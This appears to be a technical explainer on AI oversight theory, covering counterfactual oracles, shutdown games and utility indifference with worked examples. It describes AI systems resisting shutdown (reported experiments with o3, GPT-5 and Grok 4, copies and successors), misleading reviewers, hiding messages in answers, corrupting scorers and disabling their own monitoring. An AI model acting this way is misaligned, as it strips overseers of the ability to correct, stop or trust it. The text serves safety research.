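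### The counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, but its answers can still change the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system receives the highest score for accuracy.

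Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes scoring the oracle only on answers that nobody reads. Usually, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero as soon as it has answered, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone, and an automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

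Let F be the quantity in question, o the answer, and I an indicator that is 1 if an erasure hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

S is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A hidden answer can't affect F, so the oracle does best by answering E[F | I = 1], the average value of F when nobody sees the answer.

In an influence diagram, the answer is the decision node, the score is the utility node, and the erasure and the world are chance nodes. The path answer → world → score means that the plain diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the world. But three of the edges have labels:

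- answer → world is vacuous when the answer is hidden
- world → score is vacuous when people read the answer
- answer → score is also vacuous when people read the answer

As in the airlock example, the two edges on the directed path from the answer through the world to the score are never active together. Neither context-specific graph therefore contains the whole path, so the refined test from the previous section rules out the incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing a separate diagram for each case.

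The oracle must also be unable to predict whether people will read its answer. If it could predict that they would, it would have no incentive to be accurate or to avoid a harmful answer, because every answer that people read earns zero reward. An oracle that can't predict this does best by always answering as if no one will read the answer.

### What the oracle forecasts

Suppose we ask the oracle for the probability q that a bank will fail this month. Its loss is (1 − q)² if the bank fails and q² if it doesn't. The chance of failure is 0.3 if no forecast is published and 0.2 + 0.6q if people read a forecast of q.

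An oracle that we score on published forecasts has an expected loss of

(0.2 + 0.6q)(1 − q)² + (0.8 − 0.6q)q² = 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q²

| Forecast | Chance of failure once people read it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 0.5, and it has the highest expected loss. If q is the forecast and p is the chance of failure once it is published, the expected loss is (p − q)² + p(1 − p), where the first term measures the forecast's error and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecast of 0.5 makes the first term zero but maximizes the second. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are both wrong by 0.2, but they make the bank's fate predictable enough that the oracle's expected loss is lower than with the correct forecast. A proper scoring rule encourages honest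 forecasts only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

If we score only hidden forecasts, the expected loss is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest at q = 0.3. The frequency of erasures affects training, because the oracle gets feedback only from erasures, but once the oracle has the correct probabilities, the frequency doesn't change its best forecast, because it scales the expected loss of every forecast equally.

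The disadvantage is that the forecast is wrong for the people who read it. After they see 0.3, the true chance is 0.38. Armstrong and O'Rourke found a similar gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its baseline profit if the forecast was hidden, and 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast if it was published. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed too low. For a company with a baseline of 6, the network would forecast 6 and the company would earn 7.8. A network trained on published forecasts could have correctly predicted 10.5. Thorstad calls the performance lost to a safety measure a "safety tax".

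### Shutdown games

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study shutdown with a family of influence diagrams that Carey's thesis calls shutdown games. The AI makes a first decision, D₁. A human then either requests a shutdown (H = 0) or doesn't, and the AI makes a second decision, D₂, such as whether to comply. S is 0 if the AI and any subagents it has created actually stop. U is the human's utility, with zero as the neutral level. The basic path is D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U, but other arrows are possible, such as D₁ → S if the AI can create a subagent that ignores requests.

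They define three conditions:

- The AI is obedient if P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- The human is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, their expected utility is higher with a shutdown than without one.
- The AI is cautious if a shutdown would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Such a policy never gives the human negative expected utility. The human requests a shutdown whenever it would be better, and the AI complies, so the AI continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The human's expected utility is therefore at least what it would be if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that this is at least zero. Without caution, the AI could make itself indispensable, so even a vigilant human would never ask it to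 stop.

Obedience requires that, when H = 0, S be independent of everything the AI does. A switch that cuts the power can achieve this by making the edge D₂ → S vacuous in that context, whatever the AI's policy. The AI can also achieve it by choosing to comply, even though a different choice would have kept it running. Both satisfy the definition, but the second works only while the AI keeps that policy.

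Thorstad reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on this second kind of obedience. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and answered further questions 88% to 95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Compliance in these tests depended heavily on the wording of the request, which would have no effect on a switch that cuts the power.

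Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form of obedience that covers only requests the human actually makes. An AI can satisfy this trivially by talking the human out of ever making a request. The do-operator in the full definition prevents this.

Vigilance requires H to be 0 whenever a shutdown would be better, whatever the AI did at D₁. So D₁ → H must be vacuous in those cases, but D₁ can still affect H in others, for instance by prompting unnecessary shutdowns. In the review example, even if the logs reveal every fault and continuing with a fault is harmful, reviewers behind a sealed gate are not vigilant, because they let 10% of faulty runs continue.

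Caution doesn't require context-specific independence, but it would help. If the human's utility is always zero after a shutdown, the edge D₁ → U is vacuous when S = 0, and every policy is cautious. This condition is hard to arrange for an AI that runs an electricity network.

### Utility indifference

Another approach is to change the agent's utility function so that it doesn't care whether a shutdown happens. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, first worked out the idea, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply it to a shutdown button. Let U_N be the utility function for the agent's normal task, U_S one that rewards shutting down, and a the agent's action before anyone might press the button. The agent maximises

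- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a) if someone does

where f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The correction f(a) makes the agent's expected utility equal to E[U_N | not pressed; a] in both cases. The agent therefore won't sacrifice any normal utility just to change the chance of a press. In the earlier example with a bonus for full reports, an agent that saw an open gate would write one only if the bonus exceeded 0.16. If we make that agent indifferent to being halted, any positive bonus is enough.

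Soares and colleagues raise two objections to their own formula. The first is that the agent won't use any resources to keep its subagents under control. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If it leaves this feature out, E[U_S | pressed; a] falls, but f(a) rises by the same amount, so the agent loses nothing. The problem comes from the minus sign in f(a). The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* cites a general warning to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

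The second objection is that the agent has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | not pressed; a] is 10. The agent therefore builds the device, even though it doesn't affect the coin.

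This kind of selection can also give an indifferent agent a reason to mislead reviewers. Suppose hidden faults come from shortcuts that raise the agent's score, so that continuing is worth 1 with a fault and 0.5 without one. With the gate open, 2.7% of the runs that continue after a full report have a fault, compared with 15.6% after a brief one. An indifferent agent's expected utility is therefore 0.514 with a full report and 0.578 with a brief one. Indifference reduces the agent's gain from giving a brief report, but only from 0.14 to 0.064.

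Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, replaces the conditional expectations with interventions. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)]

If something outside the model forces every run to continue, 20% of runs have a fault whichever report the agent writes. Both reports are then worth 0.6, so the agent loses its reason to mislead reviewers. The second term also gives the agent a reason to keep its subagents stoppable.

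Carey and Everitt use the same diagram for both methods. In it, the agent treats its first decision as having no influence on the human's request. The diagram is accurate for causal indifference, but it is accurate for utility indifference only if no hidden variable affects both the request and the agent's utility. Here, the fault is a hidden variable that affects both.

Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the human informed. If brief reports take slightly less effort, a causally indifferent agent will write them, and reviewers with an open gate will catch 30% of faults instead of 90%. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, agents built with either method manipulate the human for an unrelated gain and then obey every instruction, leaving the human with an expected utility of −1/4. Carey and Everitt prove that both methods can produce instructable agents, but their proof assumes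 that an indifferent agent will ensure vigilance.

They also propose imposing obedience, vigilance and caution directly as constraints on the agent's policy, but acknowledge that checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. A designer who had that function could have the agent maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions.

### When the action affects the context

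The argument for the counterfactual oracle fails if the answer can influence whether it is hidden. Suppose erasures happen at random 1% of the time, but a filter also withholds any forecast of 0.9 or more as too alarming, and the automated system scores those forecasts too, with a score of 1 minus the loss. The honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.79 if it is hidden, so it averages 0.0079 overall. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.43, but it is always hidden. The oracle will therefore forecast 0.9, because its average score is more than fifty times that of the honest answer.

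Armstrong recommended tying indifference to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change. This works for an oracle, because a random device can decide which answers to hide, but not for a shutdown request, which is useful only if it depends on what the agent does. Shutdown schemes therefore have to work even though the agent influences the context.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if no policy can change its probability, whatever the agent has seen so far. They illustrate the problem with riggable events using a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to people who wear them. The robot gains a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband and loses a point if a random check, made 1% of the time, finds a wristband error. It earns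 about 0.50 points per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look adult, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

One of their remedies counts drink sales only for customers who were randomly checked, much as the oracle's score counts only after an erasure. The robot can't influence who gets checked, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

An event can be unriggable and still be an unsafe context. In the version of the review with an automatic scan, an agent that couldn't see the fault couldn't change how often the gate was sealed, but its report still changed which runs had a sealed gate. The refined test therefore doesn't apply.

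An agent may also avoid contexts where its action doesn't matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version of utility indifference, in which an agent that reaches a state with a shutdown button gets the same reward whether or not it shuts down. The agent can still have an incentive to avoid such states, or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

Agents can affect the context in deployed systems too. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

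*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle for which erasures happen only in the imagined world it uses for planning, so there is no physical erasure for its answer to influence. The design relies instead on the planning world staying as the designers specified it.

### When influence takes another route

Even if an erasure is random, a hidden answer might reach someone, but a small leak does little harm when the answer is a single number. If staff find 10% of hidden forecasts in a log file and react as ordinary readers would, the best forecast for the bank moves only from 0.3 to 0.295, because a larger shift would lose the oracle more on the other 90% than it could gain from these readers.

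Free text is more dangerous, because an answer could contain both an honest forecast and a message to whoever finds it. Adding the message doesn't reduce the oracle's reward, so even a tiny chance of a leak could give the oracle a reason to include it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, addresses this by restricting the oracle to a short list of answers that people have judged safe.

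An answer might also corrupt the automated system that scores it, which would let the oracle earn a high score without forecasting accurately or influencing any reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly assume that the scoring system can't be manipulated.

They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Suppose the operators keep asking fresh copies until people have read an answer. Every hidden forecast is then followed by a published one, so the chance of failure is no longer 0.3. If each copy takes the others' answers as given, they all forecast 0.5. If training compares whole policies and every copy uses the same one, changing the policy also changes the published forecast and so affects the world, even though each copy's own hidden answer still has no effect. The expected loss is then 0.2 + 0.2q − 0.2q² again, and the best forecasts are 0 and 1.

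Subagents play the same role in a shutdown game. A power switch may make D₂ → S vacuous for the original system, while D₁ → S stays active through a copy on another machine. An overseer who checks only whether the original process has stopped would miss the copy.

### When the agent's goals outlast the episode

The label on world → score describes the score for one question. If the oracle cares about its total score over several questions, a published answer can affect that total by changing what happens later.

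Suppose an oracle answers two questions, each with a 1% chance of erasure, and a published answer to the first could make the second event certain. That certainty would raise the expected score on the second question from 0.79 to 1 if the second forecast were hidden. If the first forecast is hidden, shifting it away from 0.3 lowers its expected score by the square of the shift. The oracle would accept a shift of up to 0.45 in exchange for the gain on the second question. Making erasures rarer doesn't help, because it shrinks the gain and the loss by almost the same proportion.

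Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each oracle to care only about its current episode. They note that low-bandwidth oracles need the same restriction, because a series of individually safe answers could add up to a dangerous message.

Ending the episode in the training code doesn't guarantee that the trained system's goals end there. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that a system whose parameters are frozen receives no rewards after training, but still acts as if it were maximising the reward used in training. Their diagrams therefore predict its behaviour only if this description is accurate. If training has produced a system whose goal is for its forecasts to come true, the edge from the world to its utility is active even when people read the answer, and the plain diagram's warning applies.

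Utility indifference has a similar weakness. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent's expected reward wouldn't change if it deleted the correction that makes it indifferent, so it has no reason to protect the correction when it modifies itself. Armstrong expects a self-improving agent to keep its indifference unless it has a reason not to, but warns that this isn't guaranteed. An agent that cares about what happens after it shuts down may also have a reason to leave behind a successor, even if it obeys every request to stop.
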